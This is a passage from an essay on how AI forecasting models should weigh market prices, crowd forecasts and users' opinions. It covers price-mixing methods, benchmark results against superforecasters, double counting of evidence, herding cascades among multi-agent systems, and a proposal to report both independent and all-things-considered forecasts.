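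In a smaller experiment with 100 events, the researchers removed the news, the prices or both from the prompt. Models given only the prices did almost as well on average as models given both, though their results varied more, so most of the improvement from this information came from the prices. This shows that the prices were informative and that the models used them to some extent, but not that the models gave the prices the right weight.

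The researchers also describe the models as more conservative than the market. When the market considered an event almost certain, most models gave it a lower probability, and Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability near 100%. However, this comparison includes only outcomes that occurred, so a lower forecast is always worse, though it would have been better for outcomes that didn't occur. Even if the models were too cautious overall, they may have given the price too little weight, or weighed it correctly and then hedged. A log-odds regression on all the markets could distinguish between these explanations.

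Prophet Arena also shows that the efficient weight on the market price depends on timing. Several models beat the market on forecasts made long before an event, but the market responded faster to late news and was more accurate near the end. An efficient model should therefore give the price more weight as the event approaches, and researchers should estimate the weights separately for early and late forecasts.

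### Mixing the price in again

If a model gives the market too little weight, one can correct its forecast afterwards. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) does this for markets on what companies will mention in their earnings calls. The simplest method it considers is to put the price in the prompt without explaining how to use it. Its own method, market-conditioned prompting, tells the model to start from the price and revise it in light of the available text. A further method, MixMCP, then averages the revised forecast with the price again:

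mixture = α × price + (1 − α) × revised forecast.

The second step is there because, according to the paper, models can overreact to weak or noisy cues even when prompted to start from the price. A model that does this gives the market price too little weight.

The best value of α measures how much it under-defers. If the revised forecast gives the model's own evidence a weight of *k*, the mixture gives it (1 − α)*k*. The mixture is efficient when this equals *h*, so the best value is

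α = 1 − *h*/*k*.

This is the same as the slope in Chen and Jiang's regression for human analysts, so fitting α to known outcomes is their efficiency test. The sign of α has the same meaning as the sign of their slope, and random variation in the revised forecasts pushes α up in the same way. If the AIA Forecaster saw the prices on FB-Market, its weight of 0.14 on the price is an estimate of α and implies that it overweighted its own evidence by about 16%.

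If MixMCP beats the revised forecast, that is evidence that the model did not combine the two sources well by itself.

### The efficient weight on the crowd as models improve

The better a model's own forecasts become, the less weight it should give the crowd. The table uses the formula for *h*, with a crowd that scores 0.11 and a *D* of 0.05:

| Score of the model's own forecasts | Efficient weight on the crowd | Score of the best combination |
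|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.110 |
| 0.13 | 0.7 | 0.106 |
| 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.098 |
| 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.086 |

When the model and the crowd are equally accurate, each should get half the weight, and combining them helps most. The weights also depend on how much their forecasts differ. If *D* were only 0.02, a model that scored 0.13 should follow the crowd completely.

Models have become much better at forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that as of October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench scored 0.101 (lower is better), ahead of the median member of the public but behind superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, who scored 0.081. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, more recently announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that models had probably caught up. In *FutureEval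 Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring, but about 20 points a year earlier.

If the two teams are about equally accurate, each should give the other's forecast about half the weight. A single model probably deserves less weight than a team of ten bots. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, AI in May 2026, when Gemini 3.1 was the best model, was approaching the accuracy of the Metaculus crowd but was still far less accurate than the professionals. By that estimate, a single model should have given the crowd's forecast somewhat more than half the weight.

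Schoenegger and colleagues' advice to GPT-4 that single forecasters rarely beat the crowd was therefore probably good in 2023, but it could make a current model defer too much. Estimates of *h* go out of date as models improve, so researchers need to repeat them for each new model.

They also need to know whether a model saw crowd forecasts before making the forecasts that were scored. In the original *ForecastBench* results, the most accurate models had all seen crowd forecasts for the market questions. Their scores therefore measure final forecasts, *f*, and using those scores as *B*<sub>m</sub> would overstate the weight the models' own views deserve. The same problem arises if a bot in a tournament can look up market prices.

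### When an efficient forecast is not the most useful one

We have so far treated the forecast with the smallest expected error as the best one, but it can mislead users, who often combine a model's answer with their own opinion. Suppose a user says 80% and the model's own forecast is 40%. If their evidence is independent and both started from even odds, their log-odds of 1.39 and −0.41 add up to 0.98, so the efficient combination is 73%. If the model reports 73% and the user treats this as a second opinion, the user counts their own evidence twice, adding 1.39 again and reaching 91%. If the model had reported 40%, the user would have reached the correct 73%.

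This is a serious objection to treating efficiency as the only goal. A model that always reports its own view has a movement slope of zero, so under this test it under-defers to every well-informed user. But a user who plans to combine the two views themselves needs the model's own view. The 73% forecast is more useful to someone who will act on the model's number directly, while the 40% forecast is more useful to someone who wants a second opinion. If the model tells the user that it has already taken their view into account, the user can also just adopt the 73%.

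Double counting can also happen when software combines the forecasts. On MarketLiquid, the best combination gave the AIA Forecaster about a third of the weight and the price two thirds. If the AIA Forecaster had already mixed in the price in those proportions before the researchers combined the two again, its own evidence would get only a ninth of the weight, and the combination would lose 44% of its advantage over the price alone.

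### Cascades among models

The problem gets worse when many models are shown each other's answers. Suppose nine models each have independent evidence that is right 60% of the time, and all nine recommend the same one of two options. If they answered independently, that option is about 97% likely to be the better one. If the other eight copied the first, it is only 60% likely. A tenth model given the nine recommendations can't distinguish these cases without information about how the others reached their answers. This can happen even if every model weighs its evidence efficiently. Once the earlier answers outweigh a model's own evidence, its best choice is to follow them, but its answer then adds no information for the next model.

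Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested how large groups of models behave in this situation. They generated 48 new songs and had simulated listeners, each with a different personality and taste, pick four by title, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. Each group used a single model, and the listeners took turns. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran

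- one group of 1,440 listeners who saw no recommendations,
- eight groups of 720 who saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and
- eight groups of 720 who also saw the songs in order of popularity.

For all 13 models, showing the counts moved recommendations away from those of the independent group. It also made the results much less predictable, since different songs became popular in different groups. When the songs were listed in order of popularity, the first 30 listeners' choices predicted a song's later success better than its popularity in the independent group did, again for every model.

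The researchers compared these results with Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose songs to download. On average, the models' recommendations diverged from the independent ones about nine times as much as people's choices did when the songs were in random order, and four times as much when they were in order of popularity. People also tended to correct early mistakes. In 15 of 16 human groups, later choices were closer to independent tastes than earlier choices were. The models' recommendations did not consistently move in that direction.

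Reasoning models herded less than others, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs were in order of popularity. More capable models generally herded less, so the problem may shrink on simple tasks like this one as models improve. The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to different songs and chose how many to try. Following the counts to some extent is reasonable, because they contain some information about which songs listeners like. But Hashemi and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the recommendations with, so the experiment can't show how much following would have been efficient. It does show that small early differences can have large effects on a group. A test that shows each model one fixed opinion can't detect such effects.

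### Asking for two forecasts

A good way to address both problems is to ask the model for two forecasts, an independent one that leaves out the stated opinion and an all-things-considered one that includes it. In the earlier example, the model would report 40% and 73%, and the user could use whichever suits their purpose. In a group, models could pass on their independent forecasts and act on their all-things-considered ones, so later models would receive nine independent opinions instead of one opinion and eight copies of it.

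The all-things-considered forecast should pass the efficiency test, with *k* equal to *h*. The independent forecast shouldn't respond to the user's opinion at all, however reliable the user is, so its movement slope should be zero. The easiest way to ensure this is to request the independent forecast in a separate conversation that doesn't contain the opinion, as in the standard procedure for measuring *m*. If the user has already stated their opinion, the model has to set it aside. A researcher can test whether it does by giving the model different opinions and checking that its independent forecast stays the same.

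Sharing independent forecasts helps only if they contain different information. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 Metaculus questions independently, then read each other's forecasts and reasoning and revise their own. They measured accuracy by log loss, which is higher the less probability a forecast gave to what happened. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked together from the same background information, the log loss of their median forecast fell from 0.501 to 0.481, a small but statistically significant improvement. Comparing medians is a stricter test than checking whether each model improved, because the median of the first forecasts already combined all three. Groups of three copies of one model didn't improve, possibly because the copies made the same mistakes.
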